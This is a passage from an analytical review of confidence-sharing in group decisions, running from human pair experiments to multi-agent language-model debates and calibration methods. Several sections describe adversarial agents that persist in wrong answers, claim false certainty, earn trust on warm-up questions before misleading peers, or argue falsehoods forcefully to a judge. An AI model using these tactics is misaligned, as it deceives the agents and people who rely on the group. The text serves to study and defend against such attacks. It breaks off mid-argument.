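The weaker partner does harm because confidence measured this way doesn't show how noisy their perception is. They add as much noise to the total as the stronger partner but less signal. If the partners could communicate the signal and its reliability separately, they could give the weaker partner's signal less weight. The pair's sensitivity would then be √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never lower than the better partner's.

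The weaker partner can be very overconfident by the usual definition of calibration, even though Bahrami and colleagues describe the partners as communicating their confidence accurately. At a level of difficulty where the stronger partner is right 84% of the time, a weaker partner with a fifth of the sensitivity is right 58% of the time. If each converts their confidence into a probability, treating all contrast differences as equally likely beforehand, the stronger partner states 82% on average and the weaker one 75%. The pair is right 80% of the time, less often than the stronger partner alone. If the pair correctly discounted the weaker partner's confidence, it would be right about 85% of the time.

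The results followed the model fairly closely. In the first experiment, 15 pairs of people with similar sensitivity outperformed their better members. In the second, the researchers added visual noise to the displays of one partner, both partners or neither. Pairs still outperformed their better member when both partners had the same amount of noise. When only one had it, pairs did no better than their better member on average, and most of those with a sensitivity ratio below 0.4 did worse. The participants did not know about the noise, so they had no reason to trust one partner less. An agent that unknowingly answers a question outside its competence puts its group in a similar position.

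Two more experiments tested what made collaboration work. Pairs beat their better member when they could talk, even if they never learned the right answer, but not when they could share only their choices, even if they learned after each trial who had been right. Sharing confidence therefore helped when the partners were about equally good. Each experiment had only 11 to 15 pairs and used a visual task, so the 41% threshold may not apply to other kinds of question.

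The formula extends to larger groups if their members' errors are independent. With n members, the group's sensitivity is the sum of the individual sensitivities divided by √n. Adding a weaker member to a group of equals then helps only if the newcomer's sensitivity is more than √(n(n − 1)) − (n − 1) times that of each existing member, where n includes the newcomer. This threshold is 41% for a second member, 45% for a third and 49% for a tenth. It rises slightly as the group grows, but a weak newcomer also does less harm to a larger group.

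### Later studies of confident people in groups

*Does interaction matter?* (2014) describes an earlier study in which always taking the surer person's answer did better than either member of a pair, without any discussion between them. But this rule fails on questions where most people are confidently wrong. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) describes later experiments by the psychologist Asher Koriat, in which pairs kept relying on confidence when it was misleading and so did worse than individuals.

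Some people are more confident than others on almost any question. Blanchard and colleagues note that such a person can dominate joint decisions without being right more often. People partly correct for this by moving their confidence closer to their partner's. But the less confident partner tends to move further, so the pair can end up more confident without being more accurate. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) cites a study in which working together increased decision errors more in overconfident pairs than in others.

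Blanchard and colleagues tested 105 pairs on general knowledge questions, which participants answered alone, after seeing their partner's answer and numerical confidence, or after talking the question over. In pairs with at least one habitually confident member, accuracy improved more when they talked than when they only saw the numbers. Pairs of two less confident people gained about equally from both. Conversation may let partners find out whether a high number is justified. This is less likely to help with questions of judgement, where people cannot easily explain their reasons. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018) argues that confidence has the most influence on such questions, and that when a problem has a demonstrable solution, a person who knows the answer can sometimes convince others without seeming very sure.

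Confidence may have less influence in larger groups. In *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making* (Coucke, Heinrich and colleagues, 2024), groups of two to four people picked the odd one out of four briefly shown patches. Each person privately recorded an answer and a confidence level. The group then decided without speaking, by moving their fingers across a touchscreen until they all reached the same target. The more confident a person was, the more likely the group was to choose that person's answer, but this effect was smaller in larger groups, especially for wrong answers.

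The groups were right about 11 percentage points more often than their average member, but about 5 points less often than their best member. Only 11 of the 44 groups beat their best member. Groups whose members were similar in accuracy did not gain more than others, unlike the pairs Bahrami and colleagues studied. The groups communicated only through movement, which may explain why their results differed from the pairs'.

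### An agent that never changes its mind

An agent can also gain influence in a discussion by persisting. In 1990 the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published a model of how people's opinions change as they hear from each other. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to groups of language-model agents.

In the model, agent i's belief b_i(t) is a list of the probabilities it gives to each possible answer in round t. Its next belief combines its initial belief s_i, its current belief and the beliefs of its peers:

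b_i(t + 1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i)[α_i b_i(t) + (1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)].

Stubbornness γ_i is how strongly agent i holds to its initial belief, and α_i is how much of its current belief it keeps when it hears from others. The weights w_ij add up to 1 and represent how much each peer j influences agent i. If a peer's stated confidence makes agent i pay more attention to that peer, w_ij is larger.

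Suppose two of three agents are open-minded and start with a belief of 0.9 in the right answer. The third gives the right answer a probability of 0 and never changes its mind. The open-minded agents have no attachment to their initial beliefs (γ = 0), and in each round they give half the weight to their current belief and half to the average of their two peers' beliefs. Their belief x then becomes 0.5x + 0.5 × (0.5x + 0.5 × 0) = 0.75x in each round. It falls to 0.68, 0.51 and 0.38, so by the third round they prefer the wrong answer, and after ten rounds it is about 0.05.

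The third agent is the only one that never changes its belief, so the others eventually adopt that belief however little weight they give it, though a smaller weight makes this take longer. If the third agent has a tenth of the peer influence instead of half, x shrinks by only 5% per round and stays above one half until the twelfth round. By stating high confidence, a persistent agent can therefore win the others over faster, and a short discussion limits the damage. In this model, an honest agent that is wrong and won't reconsider has the same effect as a malicious one.

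If the other agents also hold on to their initial beliefs to some extent, the group settles on a mixture of everyone's starting opinions. Abedini and colleagues derive how much of this mixture comes from one completely stubborn agent, which they treat as an attacker. Of the three positions compared, the attacker's share is largest at the centre of a star network, where it communicates with all the other agents and they hear only from it. The share is smaller when all the agents communicate with each other, and smallest when the attacker is at the edge of a star.

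Consider a group of one attacker and five ordinary agents, where each ordinary agent gives 11% of the weight to its initial belief and splits the rest equally between its current belief and its peers. If the attacker has a fifth of the peer influence on any agent that also listens to other peers, the formulas give it 83% of the weight in the group's average opinion from the centre of a star, 54% in a fully connected group and 40% from the edge of a star. These shares include the attacker's own opinion, which is a sixth of the average. Halving its influence lowers its share to 41% in the fully connected group and 30% at the edge, but leaves it at 83% at the centre, because the agents around it have no other peer to listen to.

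### The stubborn agent tested with language models

Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions with six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The agents discussed 200 multiple-choice questions, 100 on common sense and 100 on choosing the right software tool. Each discussion lasted ten rounds, and in every round the agents reported a probability for each option. The researchers gave one agent a randomly chosen wrong answer, presented it in the prompt as the agent's own belief, and instructed the agent to keep defending it.

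The researchers fitted the model's parameters to the reported probabilities afterwards. The fitted equations explained 85% to 98% of the variance, depending on the language model and question set. When the researchers fitted the parameters only to the rounds up to the seventh, the equations explained 77% to 97% of the variance in the last three rounds. However, beliefs usually settle within ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after the seventh round might also have done well.

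The effect of the attacker's position supports the theory better. Abedini and colleagues took only the questions that all the honest agents got right by the end when there was no attacker, and measured how often the attacker turned an honest agent's initially right answer into a wrong one. In groups of six, the rate was 65% with the attacker at the centre of a star, 33% when every agent communicated with every other, and 24% with the attacker at the edge of a star. The order was the same for each family of models, although some were much easier to persuade than others.

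Increasing the group from four agents to eight usually lowered the attacker's success rate, but this helped less when the attacker was at the centre. Prompts that made honest agents more persuasive also helped most models, especially when combined with prompts that made them more stubborn. The smallest model, Ministral-3-14B, remained easy to capture regardless of its prompt. A drawback of stubbornness is that honest agents will also resist peers that are right.

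To limit the attacker's influence, Abedini and colleagues had a central system give each agent a trust score and show it next to the agent's name in every message that the others read. They prompted the agents to give this score more importance than the number of agents behind an answer. In one version, the system calculated the score by squaring the agent's accuracy on ten warm-up questions with known answers, so an agent that got eight right had a score of 0.64. The scores then stayed fixed.

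They also tried an attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly before pushing wrong answers. They tested it against fixed scores and against scores that the system kept updating on a random 20% of later questions. The table gives the attacker's success rate in percent, averaged over the three positions and both question sets.

| Model | No trust scores | Fixed scores | Fixed scores, attacker honest in warm-up | Updated scores, attacker honest in warm-up |
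|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49 | 21 | 78 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 3 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 | 2 | 83 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9 | 2 | 95 | 15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10 | 5 | 46 | 17 |

Trust scores protected all five models from an attacker that gave wrong answers from the start, but an attacker that first earned a high score did far more damage than it could have done without scores. GPT-OSS-120B agents resisted the attacker nine times out of ten when they had only its arguments, and almost never when its messages came with a high trust score. This is indirect evidence about confidence figures, because the score was not the attacker's own stated confidence. It does show that a misleading number can strongly influence agents if their prompt tells them to rely on it.

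Updating the scores reduced the damage, and Abedini and colleagues call this an effective countermeasure. For three of the five models, though, the attacker still succeeded more often than without any trust scores. The method also needs a steady supply of questions with known answers and a system that the attacker can't tamper with. Even then, the system would rarely catch an attacker that lies only on the few questions it targets.

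## Experiments in which an agent falsifies its confidence

Zheng and colleagues tested CP-WBFT only with weak models that had not been told to exaggerate their confidence. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran the same protocol with an agent that always claims to be certain.

Most groups had seven agents: four copies of a strong model, two of a weaker one, and one adversary. In every round, the adversary claimed a confidence of 1.0 for an answer that a weak model had given to a different question. The other six followed the protocol, in which agents adopt the answers of more confident neighbours and the group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. The agents were linked in a fully connected network, a random network, or a sparse network with as few links as possible for a given resistance to faulty agents.

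The table shows accuracy in the fully connected network before and after the agents compared confidence. The group tested on HMMT-25, a set of problems from a university-run mathematics tournament, had three adversaries and no weak agents.

| Questions | Strong and weak models | All agents (%) | Strong agents (%) | Weak agents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MATH competition problems | GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.7 → 42.3 | 81 → 50 | 23 → 49 |
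| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5, GPT-4o | 69.0 → 14.3 | 85 → 17 | 72 → 17 |
| MATH-500 (500 problems) | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.6 → 45.5 | 68 → 47 | 44 → 47 |
| Five commonsense benchmarks | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.7 → 34.7 | 53 → 38 | 50 → 37 |
| AIME 2025 competition problems | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B | 61.9 → 0.0 | 78 → 0 | 62 → 0 |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol, none | 57.1 → 5.7 | 100 → 10 | – |

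Across the three networks, the average loss was 8.7 to 17.5 points on the 100 MATH problems and 32.4 to 54.7 points on the 30 commonsense questions. In every row of the table, one strong agent answering alone would have done better than the group.

The averages over all agents include the adversaries, which partly hides the damage. On the 30 commonsense questions, the adversary was wrong every time, so the accuracy of the six honest agents alone fell from 81% to 17%. On HMMT-25, all four GPT-5.6 Sol agents began with the right answer to every problem. They were four of the seven agents, so a plain majority vote would have solved the whole set, while CP-WBFT solved 10% of it.

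### Why weak agents gained while strong agents lost

In a fully connected group, CP-WBFT leaves the agents with nearly the same answer. On the 100 MATH problems, this shared answer was right about half the time, which was better than the weak agents had done alone (23%) but worse than the strong agents had (81%). On the 30 commonsense questions, it was right only 17% of the time, which was worse than either kind of agent had done alone.

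The shared answer was sometimes right even though the adversary always claimed a confidence of 1.0, probably because an agent gives up its answer only if a neighbour's confidence is strictly higher. A strong agent that also states 1.0 therefore keeps its answer. Both answers then have an average confidence of 1.0, and the number of supporters breaks the tie. If this explanation is right, the group was right mainly on problems where the strong agents also stated 1.0.

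If so, good calibration makes honest agents easier for the adversary to win over. A strong agent that accurately states 0.95 loses to the adversary, but would not if it exaggerated and stated 1.0. The AIME result fits this. AIME problems are hard, so a model has more reason to state less than 1.0 on them, and no right answer survived in the fully connected group.

Adding honest agents did not help either, as expected from the arithmetic for this rule. On 30 MATH problems, a fully connected group of seven agents with one adversary reached a correct majority 33% of the time. With two more strong agents and still one adversary, the result was also 33%.

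In the sparse network, the weak agents finished ahead of the strong ones on the 100 MATH problems, 58% to 48%. The rule alone does not explain this. The difference probably depends on which agents had the adversary as a neighbour.

### Did the lie cause the damage?

Lee and colleagues conclude that a confidence figure the sender can manipulate is itself a critical vulnerability. But they did not test the same agent sending the same wrong answers with honest confidence, or run the system without an adversary. The losses therefore combine the effect of the falsely reported confidence of 1.0 with the effect of honest agents that were wrong and very confident.

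The closest comparison without a lying agent is the original test by Zheng and colleagues, which used the same two OpenAI models as the test on the 100 MATH problems. On school mathematics, the agents' average accuracy rose in all seven networks, by 1 to 39 points. This suggests that the adversary made the difference, but the comparison is loose because the original test had ten easier questions and one strong agent among six weak ones. On the original test's safety task, average accuracy fell even without a lying agent, by 11 points in a tree network and by 13 in a star network with a weak agent at the centre.

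Honest agents can state almost as much confidence as agents that lie about it. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), agents gave 24,500 first answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Only 75% were right, yet the agents' average stated confidence was 99.5 out of 100 for right answers and 97.2 for wrong ones. Under CP-WBFT, an honest wrong answer at 0.97 would usually lose to right answers at 0.99, but falsely raising its confidence to 1.0 could change the result.

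The HMMT-25 experiment rules out one of the two explanations for its result, because it had no weak agents and the strong ones were all right at the start, so every wrong answer came from an adversary. It is still unclear what confidence an adversary would have stated if it had been honest. If it had checked the recycled answer against the new question, it would have stated a confidence near zero and no agent would have followed it. If it had passed on the weak model's original confidence, that figure might have been high enough for the wrong answer to win anyway.

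Lee and colleagues also varied the mix of agents on 30 MATH problems, always with four strong agents and three others. The next table gives their averages recalculated for the honest agents only, assuming that the adversaries were always wrong.

| Adversaries | Honest weak agents | Fully connected (%) | Random network (%) | Sparse network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 66 → 37 | 66 → 47 | 64 → 52 |
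| 2 | 1 | 73 → 43 | 74 → 44 | 67 → 44 |
| 3 | 0 | 86 → 60 | 84 → 52 | 78 → 51 |

In the fully connected group, the honest agents lost 29, 30 and 26 points with one, two and three adversaries. The rule predicts similar losses, since a single claim of 1.0 reaches everyone and further claims of 1.0 cannot exceed it. In the other two networks, the loss grew with the number of adversaries, from 19 to 33 points and from 12 to 27, presumably because more honest agents then had an adversary as a neighbour.

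The fully connected group had its highest final accuracy with three adversaries and no weak agents. Replacing honest weak agents with adversaries raised its final accuracy from 37% (11 of 30 problems) to 60% (18 of 30). The difference could be chance, but the weak agents may have lowered accuracy by claiming a confidence of 1.0 for wrong answers, or by copying the adversary and so giving its answer extra supporters in a tie. The table lacks a row with no adversaries, which would show how much accuracy the group loses through honest overconfidence alone.

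The results for the small Qwen models offer some indirect evidence that a badly overconfident agent could do serious harm under this rule even without intending to deceive. On MATH-500, the strong agents began at 68.3% accuracy, the weak ones at 43.9% and the group of seven at 56.6%. For these averages to agree, the adversary must have been right on about 35% of the problems. Answers taken from other questions would rarely be correct, so the adversary seems more likely to have been a weak model that answered the actual question and claimed certainty every time. The strong agents still fell from 68% to 47%.

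### How far the result generalizes

Several of the tests are small. The fall from 69.0% to 14.3% comes from 30 questions, AIME 2025 has 30 problems, and the HMMT-25 percentages are also consistent with a set of 30. Losses this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain. The MATH-500 result is the most reliable of the mathematics results because it uses 500 problems and shows a similar loss to the 100 MATH problems.

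The loss also varied with the type of question. Among the five commonsense benchmarks, the fully connected group lost 24 points on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and less than one point on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The same arithmetic as for MATH-500 implies that the adversary was right on nearly 40% of the BoolQ questions, while the honest agents were right on only 57% to 60%, so the group lost less by following the adversary.

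Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of adversary, in groups of seven and nine. Anyone who tries to solve the problem can easily see that an answer to a different question is wrong, but agents in CP-WBFT replace their answers based on the confidence figures alone. Agents that read each other's reasoning might resist this adversary better, but one that sent plausible wrong answers with convincing reasoning could be harder to resist.

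They also had little incentive to find the settings that suit CP-WBFT best, because they were comparing it with a protocol of their own, in which each agent rates its neighbours' answers itself. They describe CP-WBFT as relying on self-reported confidence, which is true of the version in which agents write their confidence as a figure but not of the version that takes it from activations. Still, the conclusion about written figures hardly depends on who ran the test, because it follows from the rule.

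*Persuasion from Within* (2026), a study of attacks on groups of agents, treats stating a false confidence as too simple an attack to be worth testing. In its version of CP-WBFT, agents do not state their confidence. Instead, the program that runs the experiment computes it from the token probabilities of each agent's answer. This calculation is slightly flawed for honest agents because it also includes digits from elsewhere in the message, so a number in an agent's explanation can change its confidence.

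### A confident falsehood in front of a judge

When a judge picks the group's answer, an agent can win by sounding sure, without stating a numeric confidence. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested this on TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose wrong answers resemble common misconceptions. One agent explained the right answer in a neutral tone. Another argued forcefully for a wrong answer and admitted no doubt. A judge read both in random order, chose one and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5.

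The simplest measure is the persuasion override rate, the share of questions on which the judge chose the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna weight this by c, the judge's confidence in each decision:

weighted rate = (sum of c over the questions the judge got wrong) / (sum of c over all questions).

The confidence c is the judge's rating of itself, as a fraction of 5, multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the verdict it prefers of the two possible verdicts. This probability is between 0.5 and 1. A judge that rates itself 4 out of 5 and gives its preferred verdict a probability of 0.92 has a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

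Suppose a judge picks the false answer on three of ten questions, an unweighted rate of 30%. If c is 0.9 on the three wrong decisions and 0.5 on the seven right ones, the weighted rate is 2.7/6.2, or 44%. Swapping the two values gives 1.5/7.8, or 19%. The weighted rate is higher than the unweighted rate when the judge is more confident in its mistakes than in its correct decisions.

The experiment used five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Granite, Phi and Qwen families. Each model played all three roles. Every model sometimes sided with the false speaker, often with high confidence. Agarwal and Khanna plot the rates but don't state the numbers, so the pattern is clearer than the size of the effect.

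The word limit on arguments ranged from 30 to 300, and most models had their lowest weighted rate at 90 to 120 words. Above that, the rate rose again for Mistral 7B but stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B. The suggested reason is that very short arguments give the judge too little information to tell truth from falsehood, while very long ones give the false speaker more room to persuade.

Most of the models were misled more often on ordinary questions than on those written to trick models, but Mistral 7B and the Qwen model showed the opposite pattern. Models were also misled often on science questions and on a small category of easily confused names. In one question about names, the right answer was the football club Real Union, and the false speaker argued for Real Madrid.

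The judges usually rated their confidence lower when they had chosen the false answer. Phi-4 14B was the exception. It stayed fairly confident even when it was wrong, so a group that relied on it as a judge would get little warning of its mistakes.

This measure is weighted by the judge's confidence, so it shows how badly a speaker misled the judge, not how sure the speaker claimed to be. The experiment also has no comparison in which both speakers use a neutral tone. The judge may have picked some false answers because it already believed the misconception, so the experiment doesn't show how much a confident manner added.

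### Distorted confidence in a study of collective hallucination

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, studied how false claims spread when agents repeatedly read each other's answers. Six agents, two each from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, discussed 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. The paper models the probability that one agent adopts another's claim as

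P = σ(β₁c − β₂D + β₃S),

where c is the sender's confidence in the claim, D is how much the two agents disagree, S depends on their positions in the network, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. With a positive β₁, more confident claims spread more easily. However, this is an assumption of the model and not a finding. In the paper's algorithm for its defended system, a program uses the formula to decide which messages reach the next agent, so confident claims spread further by construction.

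The adversary is allowed to distort the confidence attached to false claims, but none of the three attacks changes only the confidence. In one, a single compromised agent plants false claims in the first round. In another, two compromised agents make matching false claims. The third corrupts the component that checks claims, so that it accepts false ones. Without a defence, the group's accuracy was 98.6% with no attack, 90.3% with the two coordinated agents, 78.1% with the single agent and 75.0% with the corrupted checker.

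Surprisingly, two cooperating agents did less harm than one, possibly because they injected fewer false claims. The coordinated attack injected 2,185, the single agent 2,720 and the corrupted checker 3,140, and the damage increased in the same order.

Jamshidi reports a measure of false confidence alongside the rate at which agents adopt false claims. When a single agent planted the claims, the adoption rate was 0.183 and false confidence was 0.660 in the first round, compared with 0.150 and 0.540 in the second. Across all three attacks on the undefended group, false confidence was about 3.6 times the adoption rate in both rounds. The two measures move together too closely to tell whether confidence caused the adoption.

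GPT-5.3 contributed about twice as much to the spread of false claims as DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.35 against 0.18). The two models stated almost the same average confidence (0.950 and 0.941), but GPT-5.3 was less accurate (71.9% against 96.2%), so the difference in spread probably comes from how often they were wrong.

Even these figures may be unreliable, because some of the paper's tables are inconsistent. GPT-5.3 overstates its accuracy by 12 points in one table and by 23 in another. Accuracy rises steadily with confidence in one breakdown, but in another it falls from 87% at medium confidence to 76% at high confidence, then rises to 96% at the highest level. One table also lists the older and much smaller Qwen2.5-7B where the others list Qwen3.8-Max.

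## Correcting stated confidence by an agent's past accuracy

A group can guard against an overconfident agent by checking how often that agent was right in the past when it stated similar confidence. A program records the agent's stated confidence in each answer and, once someone has checked the answer, whether it was right. From this record, it learns how accurate the agent has been at each level of stated confidence. On a new question, it replaces the agent's stated confidence with the corresponding accuracy and uses that to weight the agent's vote. ReConcile also rescales stated confidence before the vote, but its rescaling is fixed and does not use a record of past accuracy.

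Suppose three agents answer a yes/no question. One says "yes" with a confidence of 0.99, and two say "no" with 0.70 each. With log-odds weights, "yes" wins by 4.60 to 1.69. But only 120 of the first agent's 200 earlier answers with confidence near 0.99 were right. Its corrected confidence is 0.60, and its weight falls to 0.41. The other two have been right 70% of the time when they stated 0.70, so they keep their weights of 0.85 each, and "no" wins by 1.69 to 0.41. If the agents err independently, the probability that "no" is right is 78%.

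The result doesn't depend on the exact count. The first agent would need an accuracy above 84% to outweigh its two peers, and an accuracy estimated from 200 answers has a standard error of only about 3.5 percentage points. With 20 earlier answers, the standard error would be 11 points, and the result would be less certain.

### Three ways to learn the map

Histogram binning divides the confidence scale into bins, as ECE does, and gives every figure in a bin the share of right answers in that bin:

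g(c) = k_b / n_b,

where n_b is the number of recorded answers in the bin that contains c, and k_b is how many of them were right. This assumes nothing about the shape of the map, but every bin needs plenty of answers. If the agent is right about 60% of the time, 100 answers in a bin give a standard error of 5 points, and it takes 600 to bring it down to 2.

Accuracy estimates are unreliable in bins with few answers. An agent that was right on all ten of its answers in a bin would get a corrected confidence of 1.0 and an infinite log-odds weight. A common fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one to each bin, so that the estimate becomes (k_b + 1)/(n_b + 2). Ten right answers out of ten then give a confidence of 0.92 and a weight of 2.40, and a hundred out of a hundred give 0.99 and 4.62. Unlike a fixed cap on confidence, this allows an agent a high weight once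 it has enough right answers to support it.

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead:

g(s) = σ(As + B), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where s is the raw confidence. The program chooses A and B to give the corrected figures the best average logarithmic score on the record. With only two numbers to fit, Platt scaling needs less data than a histogram, and it also covers figures that the agent has rarely used. For example, if an agent is right 60% of the time at 0.99 and 50% of the time at 0.70, the curve through these two points has A = 1.40 and B = −0.98, and it corrects a figure of 0.90 to 0.57. The price is an assumption about shape. The curve cannot rise in one part of the scale and fall in another.

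Temperature scaling works on the model's logits, the raw scores z that it computes for each option before turning them into probabilities. It divides them all by one number, the temperature T:

q_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T).

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. On a yes/no question, T = 2 turns 0.99 into 0.91 and 0.80 into 0.67. Fitting one parameter takes even less data than fitting two, but the method requires access to the logits, so it cannot correct a number that the agent wrote. It also never changes which option is most probable, so a yes/no answer at 0.99 stays above 0.5 even if the agent is usually wrong when it is that sure.

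These maps help a group mainly by putting different agents on one scale. In the earlier example, a group that followed whichever of models P and Q was more confident was right only 70% of the time. A histogram with ten bins would raise this to 91%. P's confidences of 0.98 and 0.94 fall in the same bin, so both become 0.70. Q's confidence goes from 0.85 to 1 when it is right and from 0.60 to 0 when it is wrong. The group then follows Q whenever Q is right, and P otherwise.

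### ConfMAD: correcting figures during a debate

ConfMAD, the system in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, applies these corrections during the debate. The researchers paired OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B in some debates and with Microsoft's Phi-4 in others.

In the first round, each model answers alone and gives its reasons. A map fitted beforehand corrects the model's confidence, and the corrected figure goes into the debate history with the answer. In the next two rounds, GPT-4o mini speaks first and its partner replies after reading everything so far. The program corrects the confidence in each reply too. At the end, the group returns the answer with the higher corrected confidence, or picks at random if the two are equal.

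The raw confidence is either a number from 0 to 100 that the model writes or a number that a program computes from the total probability of the tokens in the final answer. The program takes the nth root of that probability, where n is the number of tokens, to adjust for the answer's length. A three-token answer with a total probability of 0.73 gets 0.90.

The researchers fitted a separate map for each benchmark, using only the models' opening answers to 200 to 1,000 questions with known answers. They then tested the system on 400 to 2,000 other questions from the same benchmark. The benchmarks were BIGGSM (long calculations), Big-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles), MMLU (academic knowledge) and MATH (competition problems). The table averages the results over the four benchmarks and both pairs of models. The ECE figures are from the final round.

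| Correction | Written figure: accuracy (%) | Written figure: ECE (points) | Token probability: accuracy (%) | Token probability: ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1 | 23.2 | 74.4 | 26.7 |
| Platt scaling | 76.3 | 9.5 | 76.0 | 3.0 |
| Histogram binning | 74.1 | 23.2 | 75.1 | 8.4 |
| Temperature scaling | – | – | 75.7 | 10.8 |

The same debates without confidence figures averaged 72.7%. Sharing uncorrected figures therefore added about two points, and Platt scaling added another 1.2 to 1.6.

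When two agents disagree, the baseline's majority vote is a coin toss, while ConfMAD can use the confidence figures to choose. But the average accuracy of the models' own final answers also rose, from 72.4% without confidence figures to 75.6% with written figures corrected by Platt scaling. Most of the gain therefore came from the discussion, not the final choice. Yoffe and colleagues saw almost no such effect when they put measured confidence in the prompts of much smaller models, so a model's ability to use the figures may depend on its size.

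A separate test supports this reading. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* applied only ConfMAD's final-choice step to debates between smaller open models, which had not seen each other's confidence figures. This step performed almost the same as ordinary debate. Both scored 3 to 8 points below the better single model on four benchmarks and about 4 points above it on the fifth.

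### Why better calibration brought only a small gain

With token probabilities, Platt scaling cut ECE from 26.7 points to 3.0 but raised accuracy by only 1.6 points. The final choice depends on which of the two confidence figures is higher, so a correction changes the outcome only if it reverses their order. In the ConfMAD experiments on MMLU with GPT-4o mini and Phi-4, when the models disagreed, the one with the right answer had the higher uncorrected token probability 61% of the time in the opening round and 27% in the next, well below chance. Platt scaling raised these shares to 67% and 57%, and final accuracy rose from 80.1% to 83.5%.

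Compared with using uncorrected confidence scores, Platt scaling changed accuracy by anywhere from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 5.3. It made almost no difference on MATH. The largest gains were on BIGGSM, which has only 400 test questions. Phi-4 alone scored 76.0% there, and no debate with GPT-4o mini scored above 74.8%.

Histogram binning sometimes made results worse. With written confidence scores, it lowered average accuracy by a point compared with no correction and did not improve ECE. On Big-Bench Hard, it lowered GPT-4o mini's token-probability scores so far that they were well below Phi-4's even on questions that only GPT-4o mini had answered correctly. On BIGGSM with written scores, the model with the right answer had the higher score in 22 of 82 disagreements in the first round and in none of 26 in the next. Accuracy there was 67.5%, compared with 70.8% with no correction and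 73.0% with Platt scaling.

One explanation is that a model's stated confidences cluster. If a model writes 95 for almost everything, nearly all its answers fall in one bin and receive the same corrected figure, its average accuracy. The correction erases any small difference between its sure and less sure answers, and the vote goes to whichever model has the better average.

The questions in an agent's record also have to resemble the ones that come later. On BIGGSM, Llama's stated confidence had an ECE of 68.9 points on the questions the researchers used to fit the correction. An overconfident model can have an error that large only if it gets at most 31% of the questions right, yet Llama alone got 53% of the test questions right. The two sets of questions, or the way the program marked them, seem to have differed. In the final round of the Llama debates on this benchmark, stated confidence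 was still off by 22.6 points after Platt scaling. The researchers did not test a correction fitted on one benchmark on another.

### Separate maps for each agent and stage

ConfMAD fits its confidence-correction maps to agents' opening answers but also applies them to later answers, even though agents often become more confident as they argue. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* therefore corrects each agent's stated confidence separately before and after the debate, so two agents and one round of debate produce four sets of answers to correct.

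Its correction is beta calibration, which is Platt scaling with one more parameter:

g(p) = σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + d), with a and b at least 0.

If a = b = 1 and d = 0, the stated confidence stays the same. When a and b differ, the map can adjust high confidence differently from low confidence.

The system then replaces an agent's first answer with its revised one only if the agent's corrected log-odds rose by more than a learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, a rise in corrected confidence from 0.70 to 0.80 is enough (0.54 in log-odds), but one from 0.95 to 0.96 is not (0.23). If the two agents' remaining answers agree, the system adds their log-odds. If they disagree, it picks the answer with the higher log-odds and subtracts the other's.

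This sum counts evidence twice when the agents share mistakes or have just read each other's arguments, so the researchers multiply it by a discount w, which they fit on questions with known answers. If two agents agree at 0.80 each, the combined confidence is 0.94 without a discount and 0.86 with w = 0.65. The fitted discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. For written figures, it lowered the ECE of the system's answers from 11.2 points to 6.3. The discount doesn't change the chosen answer, because multiplying both agents' log-odds by the same number doesn't affect which is larger.

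The tests covered 30 pairings of 14 open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on five benchmarks. The method ranked right answers above wrong ones better than single agents or either kind of debate tested. Its accuracy gains were small. When agents wrote their confidence as a figure, F1 changed by between −0.9 and +3.4 points compared with the better single model. The method would therefore be more useful to people who can refer doubtful answers to a person than to those who only want the best answer.

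Debate seems to have contributed little to the better ranking. When the researchers skipped it and combined the corrected first answers, the median loss was 0.08 points with token probabilities and 0.45 points with written figures. They call the version without debate substantially less effective, but the difference with token probabilities was not statistically significant.

On EZStance, where models judge a writer's attitude to a topic, correction lowered the ECE of the confidence figures that models wrote after debate to 1.7 points. But the Brier score was 0.228, not much better than the 0.24 that a model would score if it always stated 0.60 and was right 60% of the time.

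### Weights that ignore what the agent says

A group with a record of which agents tend to be right can weight them by that record alone and ignore their stated confidence. The classic example is the weighted majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth first published in 1989. Every agent starts with a weight of 1. The group returns the answer with the most weight behind it, then learns the right answer and halves the weight of every agent that was wrong.

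A short argument limits how many mistakes the group can make. Let n be the number of agents, so that the total weight starts at n. Whenever the group is wrong, at least half of the total weight was behind wrong answers, and halving that part leaves at most three-quarters of the total. After M group mistakes, the total is at most n(3/4)^M. The best agent, which made m mistakes, still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and the total can't be smaller than that. So

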